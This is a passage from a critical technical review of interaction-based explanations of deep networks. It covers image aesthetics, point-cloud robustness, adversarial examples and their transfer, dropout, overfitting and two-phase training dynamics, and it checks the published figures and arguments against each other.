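Finally, Cheng and colleagues used the loss to adjust the hue, saturation, brightness and sharpness of pictures. The edited pictures usually had richer gradations of colour, and often a sharper foreground and a more blurred background. The researchers consider them more beautiful "to some extent", but they report no ratings by other people and acknowledge that the hypothesis needs further verification. So far, the tests link high ratings to strong responses in one classifier, but do not explain why people find an image beautiful.

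Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023) later tested a related idea against human ratings of faces and paintings. In *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, they measured how far the activity in each layer of VGG-16 was concentrated in a few units. Together, these measurements explained 14 to 28 per cent of the variance in ratings, depending on the dataset. But more concentrated activity went with higher ratings in some layers and lower ratings in others, which doesn't fit a simple preference for a few strong signals.

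*Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025) found that people preferred photographs that activated fewer units in VGG19, a similar network, but the rank correlation across 4,914 images was only −0.16. Both studies measure the activity of units, not interactions between parts of the image.

*Integrative processing in artificial and biological vision predicts the perceived beauty* (Nara and Kaiser, 2024) uses a measure that comes closer to an interaction. According to Lin (2025), it compares a layer's response to the whole image with its average response to the two halves. If the halves had no joint effect, the response to the whole would be the sum of the responses to the halves, minus the response to a blank image. A large difference in pattern therefore suggests that the halves interact. Larger differences predicted higher beauty ratings for natural images in four studies. This supports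 a link between interactions and beauty, but not the more specific claim that beautiful images have a few strong patterns and many weakened ones.

### Rotating point clouds

A point cloud describes a three-dimensional object by a set of points, usually without colour, so a network has to recognize the object from its geometry. In *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied five networks for this task. They divided each object's 1,024 points into 32 regions and masked a region by moving its points to the centre of the object. They measured each network's output as the log odds of the correct category.

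Their regional sensitivity measures how much a region's Shapley value varies when the object changes. They rotated objects by up to 45 degrees around each axis, shifted them by up to 0.5 along each axis, and scaled them to between half and twice their size. They also reshaped the regions slightly to make them more like edges, surfaces or solid masses. The sensitivity is the region's highest Shapley value minus its lowest, divided by the average sum of the absolute Shapley values of all regions. These are the averages for ModelNet10, a dataset with ten categories of objects:

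| Network | Rotation | Shift | Scale | Surface structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| PointConv | 0.145 | 0.0002 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| DGCNN | 0.174 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| GCNN | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| GCNN with adversarial training | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.027 |

With 32 regions, the average region accounts for about 0.031 of the total. In the five ordinary networks, rotation therefore changes a region's Shapley value by about five times its typical size. The differences between networks mostly match their designs. PointNet processes each point separately and is the least sensitive to local structure. PointConv uses only relative positions and is barely affected by shifts. Versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN designed to ignore rotation had rotation sensitivities of 0.002 and 0.010, which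 suggests the measure works.

Comparisons between columns are less reliable because a 45-degree rotation is a large change, whereas reshaping a region moved each point by at most 0.03. The table therefore doesn't establish that networks rely more on orientation than on local structure.

The last row shows GCNN after adversarial training, in which Shen and colleagues trained it on the rotations and shifts that most increased its loss. This made it much less sensitive to both and slightly more sensitive to local structure, but reduced its accuracy from 95.1 to 91.0 per cent. On another dataset, ShapeNet, it confidently classified objects as knives when they were fully masked by moving all their points to the centre, so this masking was not a neutral baseline for the network. The same happened in all five training runs with different starting weights.

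Shen and colleagues also measured multi-order interactions. The ordinary networks had strong interactions only at very low context orders, while the adversarially trained network also had them at very high orders. They conclude that most networks fail to learn large, complex structures, but this conclusion again treats a large context as a large structure.

A bigger problem is that Shen and colleagues average the interactions over all pairs in an object before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative pairs cancel. For the toy network with its original −2, this gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at context orders 0, 1 and 2, instead of the 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83 used for its strength profile. The signed average over all pairs depends only on the average output for each number of visible regions. It is zero whenever that output rises by the same amount with each added region, however strongly individual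 pairs interact. In 2025, Deng and colleagues took the absolute value for each pair instead, and found strong high-order interactions in all five point-cloud networks they tested. The apparent failure to learn these interactions may therefore be due more to the averaging than to the networks.

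## Adversarial examples and the order of interactions

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, creates such examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

Ren and colleagues argue that attacks work mainly by disrupting interactions at high context orders, and that adversarial training protects a network by improving its low-order interactions.

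### Splitting the damage by context order

Let x be the original image and x′ the attacked one. Ren and colleagues apply the formula that divides v(N) among pairs to both images and subtract. The term v(∅) drops out because the two images are identical once every patch is masked, which leaves

v(N | x) − v(N | x′) = change in single-patch effects + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σₘ w^(m) · [I^(m)(i,j | x) − I^(m)(i,j | x′)]

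The left-hand side is the damage done by the attack, and the last term divides that damage among the context orders. The analysis ignores the single-patch effects, which are expected to be small.

For each order, they average I^(m)(i,j) over pairs and images and keep the signs. The strength profile J^(m) uses absolute values, so it would not change if an attack turned an interaction of +1 into −1. The signed average would fall, because that interaction drops by 2. However, positive and negative interactions can cancel in the signed average.

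### What the attacks changed

The experiments covered standard and adversarially trained versions of six ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, a Wide-ResNet, a DenseNet and VGG-16), as well as PointNet++. The output was the log probability of the correct class. An attack could shift each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. To make the attacks comparable, Ren and colleagues adjusted them until each lowered the correct class's score by about 8. For attacks aimed at a specific wrong class, they instead matched the change in the gap between the two classes' scores.

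In the standard ResNet-18, interactions below order 0.5n fell only a little, but the average interaction at order 0.95n dropped from 0.01 to −0.059. With most of the image visible, patches that had slightly raised each other's contribution to the correct class now lowered it. High-order interactions for the wrong class rose at the same time.

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 also lost most at high orders, but the change was spread more evenly across orders. In the table, "share" is each order's fraction of the total absolute change over the eleven orders measured. "Effect on output" is the share multiplied by w^(m), scaled so that the largest value for each network is 1.

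| Context order | Standard: share | Standard: effect on output | Adversarially trained: share | Adversarially trained: effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 0.13 | 1.6% | 0.29 |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 0.26 | 5.5% | 0.78 |
| 0.4n | 1.4% | 0.40 | 8.2% | 1 |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 0.50 | 9.5% | 0.96 |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 0.93 | 10.0% | 0.61 |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 1 | 14.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 0.84 | 16.0% | 0.15 |

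In the standard network, the change at order 0.95n is almost six times as large as at 0.7n, but once weighted, the two orders affect the output about equally. In the adversarially trained network, most of the damage comes from orders between 0.3n and 0.6n. The two networks therefore still differ after weighting, but the very highest orders no longer stand out.

Matching the attacks by their effect may explain part of the contrast. Causing the same damage to a robust network takes a larger perturbation, and a larger perturbation has more effect even when few patches are visible. In another experiment in the paper, where the attacks had equal limits, the perturbations for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 were almost twice as large as those for the standard one.

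The 200 pairs sampled per image must interact far more strongly than most, perhaps because they were close together, as in the measurements by Deng and colleagues. If the drop of 0.069 at 0.95n were typical of all pairs, that order alone would lower the log probability by about 0.8, and the 64 orders from 0.7n to 0.95n would together lower it by almost 60. The attack reduced the correct class's score by only 8. The log probability can fall further than the score because other classes gain, but hardly by that much.

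When interactions are averaged over all pairs of patches, the average depends only on the mean output for each number of visible patches, as in the study of point clouds. Its change under attack therefore depends only on how the attack's damage grows as more patches appear. The interactions change equally at all orders if the damage grows with the square of the number of visible patches, and change most at high orders if it grows faster.

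One would expect that last case from almost any successful attack. The attack optimizes the perturbation for the complete image, and masking a patch also removes the part of the perturbation in that patch. The result can therefore occur even if the attack doesn't disrupt complex, large-scale visual concepts, although Ren and colleagues interpret it as a sign of such disruption.

They also ran attacks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps on the standard ResNet-18. As the number of steps increased, the change at 0.95n rose from 0.23 to 0.61 and the change at 0.7n rose from 0.05 to 0.15. They report correlations of at least 0.96 between the number of steps and the change, but each correlation is based on only four points. The change at 0.95n stayed close to four times the change at 0.7n, so stronger attacks mostly enlarged the same pattern.

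### The mutual-information argument

Ren and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why high orders should be fragile. Their argument starts from the proposition that I^(m)(i,j) is the average information about the class Y that two patches share when v(S) is the entropy H(Y | S). With this choice of v(S),

Δv(i,j,S) = [H(Y | S) − H(Y | S,i)] − [H(Y | S,j) − H(Y | S,i,j)]

The first bracket is the information that patch i gives about the class when patch j is hidden, and the second is the information it gives when j is visible, so the difference is the information the two patches share. The proposition is correct, although the proof by Ren and colleagues contains two sign errors that cancel out.

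They infer that attacks affect high-order interactions more because a larger context contains more perturbed patches. This is plausible, but the proposition doesn't limit how much the shared information can change at any order. A larger context also contains more evidence for the correct class, which could make the interaction more stable. The argument also applies to every network, so it can't explain why the change at 0.95n was more than 100 times as large as at 0.1n in the standard ResNet-18 but only ten times as large in the adversarially trained one.

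The experiments also used a different output, the log probability of the correct class. Ren and colleagues connect this to entropy by noting that a higher log probability means lower entropy when the prediction is correct. This connection fails for adversarial examples, which the argument is about, because the network classifies them incorrectly. With two classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 has the same entropy as one that gives it 0.01, but the log probabilities are −0.01 and −4.6.

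Another difficulty with masking is that differences in entropy measure information only if the prediction for a masked image equals the average prediction over everything the hidden patches might contain. Real networks may not meet this condition. Revealing a patch could even make a network less certain on average, which can't happen with true information.

### An explanation of adversarial training

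Ren and colleagues use their cancellation ratio, averaged over images and pairs, to explain why adversarial training works. They call this average disentanglement, D^(m), and interpret a high value as a sign that interactions of order m are specific to one category. They assume that two patches represent something several categories share if the patches help the category in some contexts and harm it in others.

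Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios than standard ones, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues conclude that these networks learn small features that clearly belong to one category. Large features consist of small ones, so an attacker who wants a peacock to look like a bicycle would have to build the bicycle from pieces that are recognizably peacock. This is difficult, so the attacker has to change the small pieces themselves.

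However, D^(m) measures whether an interaction keeps its sign across contexts for one image and one category, so it doesn't compare categories. Two patches of feathers could raise the score for "peacock" in every context and do the same for several other birds. D^(m) would then be 1, although the feature is not specific to peacocks. A simpler reading is that interactions in adversarially trained networks depend less on context. To test category specificity, one would compare the same pair's interactions for several categories.

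No one has tested the second half of the explanation, that high-order features are hard to attack because of the low-order features they contain. The tabular networks that Deng and colleagues trained to favour low orders resisted attacks better, but their training also differed in other ways.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a mechanism inside the network instead. It starts from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and a small perturbation can exploit this interference. The paper cites work by Gorton and Lewis, who varied the amount of overlap and found that it controlled how vulnerable the network was. No comparable experiment has tested the interaction account on image networks. Both accounts could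 be right, because interactions describe a network's outputs, not the mechanism that produces them.

### Four defences with one explanation

Ren and colleagues use the sensitivity of high-order interactions to explain four earlier findings about defences.

One method for detecting adversarial examples uses the leave-one-out score, the only multi-order Shapley value that includes the highest-order interactions. The method's success has been attributed to this. But the score gives equal weight to the average interactions at every order, so with 256 patches, the highest order is only one of 255 terms.

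Ren and colleagues also studied recovery from adversarial examples. They ran a second attack on an adversarial example, towards the correct class, and measured how far the result was from the original image.

| Network | Distance after the attack | Distance after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 9.72 | 13.57 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 18.69 | 11.45 |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 9.67 | 13.51 |
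| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 18.55 | 13.26 |

The second attack led back towards the original with the adversarially trained networks, but further away from it with the standard ones. Ren and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater role of low-order interactions in attacks on adversarially trained networks, since these interactions depend on fewer perturbed patches.

A more direct explanation is geometric and doesn't involve context orders. Two steps of equal length at right angles end 1.41 times as far from the start as one step. For both standard networks, that distance would be 13.7, which is very close to the measured values, so the recovery seems to go in a direction unrelated to the attack. In the adversarially trained networks, the recovery must largely retrace the attack, which suggests that the direction that changes the class is similar from one point to the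 next.

The third finding is that standard networks rely partly on high-rank components of an image, roughly its fine and irregular detail. When Ren and colleagues reduced adversarial images to a quarter of their full rank, the high-order interactions recovered strongly. A further reduction affected low-order and high-order interactions alike. Removing fine detail also removes much of the perturbation, so one would expect some recovery even if the networks did not rely on that detail.

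The fourth case concerns Cutout, a training method that masks a square region of each image. Ren and colleagues argue that masking removes high-order interactions, and that randomly dropping pixels should do so more effectively. They support this with a proof about dropout, a related training method. They also applied both types of masking to adversarial examples and counted how often the network returned to the correct class. The square covered 25 per cent of the image.

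| Network | Cutout | 10% of pixels dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 7.12% | 19.62% | 35.55% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.92% | 22.46% | 33.78% | 39.18% |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 11.32% | 27.16% | 46.15% | 56.35% |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.65% | 24.65% | 39.25% | 45.74% |

Randomly dropping pixels clearly works better on the standard networks, but it also disrupts the perturbation. Dropping a pixel removes its part of the perturbation, and replacing it with the average of the surrounding pixels smooths out changes that vary quickly from pixel to pixel while keeping most of the picture recognizable. Cutout leaves three quarters of the perturbation untouched and may hide the object. The attack also stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the image was only just misclassified and a small disturbance could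 restore the correct class.

A control could separate these effects by restoring the chosen pixels to their original values instead of dropping them. This removes the same part of the perturbation without damaging the picture. If it corrected at least as many images, the removal of high-order interactions would not be needed to explain the recovery.

### Perturbations that fool other networks

A perturbation made for one network often fools others that the attacker has never examined. This is called transferability. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) found that perturbations transfer less well when their parts interact more strongly.

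The players in this game are regions of the perturbation, not of the image. For a set S of regions, v(S) is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score when only those regions of the perturbation are added to the image. Where a region is absent, the image keeps its original pixels. This avoids having to choose a baseline value, because every input is a real photograph with part of the perturbation added.

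The average interaction over all pairs is also cheap to calculate:

average of I(i,j) = average over i of [v(N) − v(N without i) − v({i}) + v(∅)] / (n − 1)

This takes 514 runs of the network for 256 regions. It follows from the earlier result that a variable's leave-one-out score minus its effect alone equals the sum of its interactions.

The theory compares attacks that take one large step with attacks that take many small ones. If one approximates the loss near the image by a quadratic function, the interaction of two perturbed pixels is

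I(i,j) ≈ δᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · δⱼ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i, and Hᵢⱼ is how much a change to pixel j alters the loss's sensitivity to pixel i. A single step follows the slope at the original image. An attack with many steps recalculates the slope along the way and can exploit the curvature, so it tends to produce larger interactions. Other researchers had found that perturbations from many steps transfer less well, presumably because they overfit the source network. Wang and colleagues combined the two findings into the hypothesis that large interactions go with poor transfer.

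Wang and colleagues' proof covers only the first finding. It uses a quadratic approximation, assumes that the entries of H are small, and ignores the clipping that keeps real perturbations within their limits. It also matches the sizes of the two perturbations only roughly, which matters because doubling a perturbation quadruples its interactions in this approximation. They therefore also compared perturbations of equal size in an experiment and got the same result.

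The approximation also makes Δv the same in every context, so a pair's interaction is the same at every context order. The theory therefore can't explain the difference between low and high orders.

To test the hypothesis directly, Wang and colleagues created perturbations of equal overall size on four networks, using various attack settings, and measured their effect on other networks. The correlation between interaction and transfer was strongly negative for each pair of networks. Each data point was an average over all images for one attack setting, so the correlation doesn't show that interactions predict which individual perturbations will transfer.

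Their tables also allow a comparison of two existing methods designed to improve transfer. The method with the smaller average interaction had the higher success rate in 18 of 26 combinations of source and target. For one of the four source networks, this was true in only two of six combinations. The average interaction therefore has some value for predicting transfer but leaves much unexplained.

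Wang and colleagues then penalized interactions while creating the perturbations. This raised success rates in nearly all combinations, often by more than ten percentage points. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changes the interactions deliberately. But the formula for the average shows that the penalty also favors perturbations that work when a region is missing and that have regions that work alone. Such redundancy may make a perturbation depend less on the details of one network, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of small interactions.

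Papers on transfer are difficult to compare. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran attacks for 100 steps, while earlier studies usually ran 10 or 20. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that the field still had no standard benchmark and proposed one.

### The later theory of transfer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, acknowledge that the 2020 version did not prove the negative correlation. They try to prove it by assuming that networks trained for the same task encode similar concepts for a given class, and that these networks often differ in which wrong class they rank second.

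Suppose the source network is given a picture of a cat and ranks "dog" second, far above the other wrong classes. The attack will push the picture towards "dog". This may not fool a target network that ranks "horse" second, because the perturbation does little to raise the score for "horse". If the source network's predictions for the wrong classes are more balanced, the attack mainly lowers the score for "cat", which should work on both networks. Zhang and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that more balanced predictions also lead to smaller interactions.

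This makes the negative correlation plausible, but it suggests that balanced predictions cause both better transfer and smaller interactions. The interactions themselves may not affect transfer, yet Zhang and colleagues call their reduction the essential reason for better transfer.

They argue that twelve existing methods all reduce interactions. The proofs use the quadratic approximation and assume that the perturbation hardly changes which of the network's units are active. Two of the proofs cover only tasks with two classes, where there is just one wrong class, so the second-ranked class can't differ between networks. For some methods, they argue by analogy. One method resembles dropout, for instance, and another uses a shallower network that is "very likely" to have smaller interactions.

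The argument for one method also relies on high-order interactions being much larger than low-order ones, but the quadratic approximation makes them equal. The twelve results therefore vary in strength, though the measured interactions did fall for the two methods in the 2020 comparison.

### Other kinds of misclassification

*Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) provides the most useful outside check. It compares correctly classified photographs with three kinds of misclassified ones: ordinary photographs, adversarial examples and photographs with artificial fog. It tests two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti. It plots the median and the middle half of the individual Δv values at each order, without first averaging over contexts, so effects with opposite signs remain visible.

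For adversarial examples, ResNet-18 again had strongly negative interactions from about 0.8n upwards. Sumiyasu and colleagues used the log odds, so this pattern doesn't depend on the log probability flattening out near its maximum. They describe the high-order interactions as stronger after an attack, while Ren and colleagues describe them as decreasing. These descriptions are consistent because a change from 0.01 to −0.059 lowers the signed value but increases the absolute value about sixfold.

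In Swin-T, by contrast, interactions shifted only slightly towards negative values and spread widely on both sides of zero. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Swin-T's greater robustness to attack. But the attack allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, although a limit of 4 was enough to fool both networks on all 1,000 images in a separate test. Sumiyasu and colleagues didn't match the attacks by how strongly they affected each network, so the attacks may have disrupted one network more than the other.

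Fog weakened the low-order interactions and moderately strengthened the high-order ones, and random noise had a similar effect on all the networks except AlexNet. Changes in high-order interactions are therefore not unique to adversarial examples, although adversarial examples cause larger ones.

In ResNet-18, the interactions for ordinary misclassified photographs were much like those for correctly classified ones. In Swin-T, the interactions at order 0 tended to be positive for correct classifications and negative for wrong ones. This difference didn't appear in DeiT-Ti, so it isn't a general property of vision transformers.

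Sumiyasu and colleagues also tested transfer. At each context order, they split the adversarial images into two halves by average interaction and compared how often each half fooled other networks. Images with higher interactions at high orders transferred better if they were made with ResNet-18, but worse if they were made with Swin-T. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the players here are image patches and the output favours the correct class, not the attack. But the reversal makes it doubtful that one relationship between interactions and transfer holds for all architectures. The test also used only 50 images, so each half contains about 25 and a single image changes its success rate by about 4 percentage points.

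## Dropout, training and overfitting

A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Interactions can be such details, because even a few variables can form many combinations, and some of these will match the training labels by chance. To study this connection, Zhang's group has examined dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, and tracked how interactions change during training.

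### What dropout does to a pattern of k variables

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at every training step and leaves all units active at test time. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced dropout in 2012 to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with several other specific units.

Let p be the probability that dropout keeps a unit in a training step. (Papers usually give the dropout rate, 1 − p, which is often 0.5.) An effect that needs k units at once then remains with probability pᵏ. For p = 1/2, this probability is 1/2 for a single unit, 1/4 for a pair and 1/16 for a group of four.

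Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to the multi-order interaction, with the units in front of the dropout layer as the players. I^(m)(i,j) is the sum of C(m,q)·K^(q), where K^(q) is the purified effect of i and j with q other units. Suppose that i and j survive but only r of the m context units do. C(r,q) then replaces C(m,q), so large patterns lose the most. If five of ten context units survive, a pattern with one context unit keeps 50 per cent of its effect, one with two keeps 22 per cent, and one with five keeps 0.4 per cent. Averaging over the random number of survivors gives

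average interaction under dropout = Σ C(m,q) · p^q · K^(q)

If dropout can also remove i and j, every term is multiplied by p². A pattern of k = q + 2 units then keeps a fraction pᵏ of its effect, as before.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dropout weakens interactions, but they have to assume that most of the components have the same sign. In the toy network, the components for variables 1 and 2 have mixed signs (3, −1 and 0), and dropout strengthens their interaction. The interaction is 1 when both other variables are present. Dropping each of the other two half the time raises the average to 3 − 2 × 1/2 = 2, because variable 3 is then absent half the time and can't cancel part of their joint effect. This average is also the pair's Banzhaf index because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, dropout at a rate of 0.5 draws contexts with the same probabilities as that index.

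The derivation also describes a fixed network with some of its units switched off. At test time no units are switched off and every pattern is complete again, so only experiments can show whether training with dropout produces a network with weaker interactions.

### An independent analysis

Two months earlier, *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) had derived the same factor pᵏ from a different definition of interaction. It defines an interaction as the part of the output's variance over the data that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can. This definition uses no baseline value and isn't specific to one input.

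They argue that this factor counteracts the growing number of possible interactions. With 25 variables there are 300 pairs but 12,650 groups of four, so a flexible network has far more chances to find a spurious interaction among four variables than between two. They write that the two rates "effectively cancel", which is too strong. For p = 1/2, the number of groups multiplied by pᵏ still rises from 12.5 for single variables to a peak of about 4,200 for groups of eight. Without dropout the peak would be at groups of 12 and 13, so dropout moves the peak towards smaller groups but does not remove it.

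Both derivations leave out the rescaling that dropout normally uses to compensate for missing units. If the surviving values are multiplied by 1/p, a product of k values keeps its average size, because pᵏ · (1/p)ᵏ = 1, but it varies widely between training steps. With p = 1/2, a product of four values is 16 times too large in one step out of 16 and zero in the others. If a model consists of just a product of k values and one weight, and training minimizes the squared error, this noise makes the best weight pᵏ times the correct one, the same factor as in the derivations without rescaling.

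A more flexible network could avoid this shrinkage. It still receives all k variables together in a fraction pᵏ of the training steps, and it could learn to treat complete inputs differently from incomplete ones. Dropout would then only slow the learning of large interactions. Lengerich and colleagues also describe dropout as lowering the effective learning rate for these interactions, but they argue that it changes the final result too.

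In their clearest experiment, Lengerich and colleagues trained small networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random features and a random target, so every effect a network learned was spurious. They measured these effects by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to the network's output. Higher dropout rates reduced the total effect and the share of it that came from interactions among more variables. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, did this only weakly, and at high settings the networks learned only a constant.

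In other tests, the data contained real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues added k random features to a collection of newsgroup documents, along with a new category that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. This fits their theory, although the new category also became rarer as k grew, from half of the documents to an eighth. For predicting bicycle rentals in New York, where hour and weekday interact, the best dropout rate was zero.

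### Penalizing interactions directly

Zhang and colleagues confirmed experimentally that networks trained with dropout have weaker interactions. In VGG-11 and VGG-19, most of the interaction strength was at low context orders, where dropout reduced it.

To connect interactions with overfitting, Zhang and colleagues gave 5 per cent of the training images random wrong labels and trained until the loss was almost zero. The network could only have learned these labels by memorizing the images. The mislabelled images' average interaction strength was 68 per cent higher than that of ordinary images for MNIST, 81 per cent higher for CelebA and 12 per cent higher for Tiny-ImageNet. Some of this difference may come from scaling, because they divided each image's interactions by the gap between its class scores. If the network is less confident about a mislabelled image, this gap is smaller and the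 scaled interactions are larger.

They concluded that dropout works by reducing interactions, and that a direct penalty should work better. Their interaction loss is added to the classification loss with a weight λ. Ideally it would be the average of |I(i,j)| over all pairs of units in a layer, but this takes too much computation. Instead, each step draws two random groups of units, A and B, with 5 per cent of the layer's units each, and a random context S from the rest. The penalty is

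[v(S ∪ A ∪ B) − v(S ∪ A) − v(S ∪ B) + v(S)]²

This penalty is stricter than the ideal version in that it also acts on interactions that cancel between contexts. For example, in the toy network with −6 in place of −2, I(1,2) is 0, but the squared difference for variables 1 and 2 is 9 in every context.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with interaction strengths in units of 10⁻⁷. The networks were trained on only a tenth of the training data, which made overfitting more severe.

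| Training | AlexNet: accuracy (%) | AlexNet: interaction | VGG-11: accuracy (%) | VGG-11: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 66.2 | 21.73 | 61.9 | 9.26 |
| Dropout rate 0.1 | 67.1 | 15.90 | 61.7 | 9.21 |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | 67.5 | 8.39 | 60.9 | 8.01 |
| Dropout rate 0.9 | 57.0 | 3.93 | 28.5 | 2.69 |
| Interaction loss, λ = 50 | 69.2 | 1.40 | 63.9 | 0.08 |
| Interaction loss, λ = 500 | 70.0 | 0.50 | 65.9 | 0.02 |
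| Interaction loss, λ = 1,000 | 64.3 | 0.23 | 66.3 | 0.01 |

Dropout weakened the interactions in both networks, but it made VGG-11 less accurate at every rate. The interaction loss did better in both. Interaction strength alone doesn't determine accuracy. AlexNet had weaker interactions with the interaction loss at λ = 50 than with a dropout rate of 0.9, yet its accuracy was 12 points higher.

The improvement was larger for some other networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-19 reached 45.2 per cent with the interaction loss, 37.6 per cent without it and 32.6 per cent with dropout. BERT, trained on a tenth of a set of movie reviews, reached 78.0 per cent with the interaction loss, 76.3 per cent without it and 77.1 per cent with dropout. Training with the interaction loss took about twice as long as training with dropout.

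The comparison somewhat favours the interaction loss, because its results use the best of several values of λ, chosen by test accuracy, while dropout was mostly tested at a single rate. Most of the comparisons also placed dropout in the early layer, where the interaction loss worked best. For VGG-19, moving the interaction loss to a late layer reduced accuracy from 45.2 to 37.4 per cent. Dropout had no consistently best position, but AlexNet scored 69.4 per cent with dropout before its first fully connected layer, almost as much as with the best interaction loss.

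### Two phases of training

Later work by the group follows individual AND and OR terms through training and sorts them by set order, the number of variables in the set. In 2024, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* described the same sequence in networks for images, text and point clouds:

- Before training, the total strength is greatest at middle set orders. With ten variables, this means sets of about five.
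- In the first phase, the middle and high orders shrink and the low orders grow, until the network has little besides effects of one or two variables.
- In the second phase, interactions of higher and higher order appear. The gap between test loss and training loss, which was small until then, begins to widen.

The interactions match the loss gap partly by definition, since the paper sets the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the gap begins to grow. But the finding that the interactions were simplest around that epoch comes from measurement.

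In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same pattern for a VGG-16 trained for 256 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet. They measured its interactions on 200 validation images, one from each category. After eight epochs, the interactions were mainly of orders one and two. Middle- and high-order interactions then grew steadily during the overfitting phase.

These curves show relative strengths, which makes the first phase harder to interpret. In these studies, an effect counts only if it exceeds 2 or 3 per cent of the average change in output between the fully masked and the complete input. An untrained network hardly reacts to its input, so this threshold starts very low and rises as the network learns. Random effects of constant size would eventually fall below it. The strength at each order is also divided by the mean over all orders, so growth at low orders lowers the values at other orders.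 Some of the apparent removal of noise may therefore only reflect the growth of useful effects. Plotting the strengths without a threshold or rescaling would show whether it does.

### A model of the two phases

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the sequence in three steps, using a model of training as linear regression under noise.

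First, they write the output on any masked input as a weighted sum of triggers. The trigger of a set T is 1 if all variables in T are present and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the effect of T. (Swapping present and masked variables turns OR terms into AND terms.) Second, they treat training as a search for the weights of the finished network. Third, they add random noise to each trigger to represent the network's unsettled state during training. The noise has variance 2^|T|·σ², which doubles with each variable added to T, just as the variance of a Harsanyi interaction does when the outputs have independent noise.

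At any stage of training, the network is then supposed to have the weights that minimize

average squared error over all masked inputs + Σ 2^|T| · σ² · (weight of T)²

The second term comes from the noise and penalizes larger sets more heavily. For example, if the finished network has a single pattern of k variables, these variables are all present in 1/2ᵏ of the masked inputs. Minimizing the expression then gives the pattern 1/(1 + 4ᵏσ²) of its final effect.

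| Set order k | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

In the model's first phase, the network loses its random initial effects and reaches the high-noise solution. In the second phase, the noise falls and patterns appear in order of size, smallest first. For the general case, Ren and colleagues state that the advantage of smaller sets shrinks as σ² falls, and they check this numerically for several numbers of variables.

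The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well in image, text and point-cloud networks. Ren and colleagues take the final effects from the trained network and choose σ² at each epoch to give the best match, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for their model. Still, a single adjustable number reproduces the strengths at all set orders at once, which might not happen if the model were wrong.

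The model's main weakness is that it assumes noise declines during training rather than deriving this from how networks learn. It also treats the noise in different effects as independent, although U({1,2}) and U({1,2,3}) are calculated from some of the same outputs. Because the target is whatever the finished network contains, the model explains the order in which patterns appear but not why a network ends up with patterns that fail on new data.

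### Which interactions carry over to new data

Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training set into two equal halves and trained one VGG-16 on each to find out which interactions generalize. They call an interaction of the first network generalizable if it is also salient in the second and has the same sign there. The idea is that a pattern learned independently from different images must reflect something real.

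More than 70 per cent of the total effect at set order 1 was generalizable, but only 32.75 per cent at order 6. Across all orders, the generalizable share was 42.7 per cent for positive effects, which raise the score of the correct class, and 31.6 per cent for negative ones.

The high figure at order 1 needs some caution because it concerns single variables, which are not interactions in the usual sense. There are also few of them, so most may be salient in both networks. If all were, and their signs were random, the signs would match for about half of them, and those would count as generalizable. With ten variables, there are 210 possible sets at order 6, so two networks are much less likely to share one by chance.

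The method also can't distinguish overfitting from ordinary variation between networks. Two networks trained on the same images from different starting weights would also differ in some of their interactions. Training such a pair and measuring how many interactions they share would show how much of the missing 57 per cent of positive effects is due to the data.

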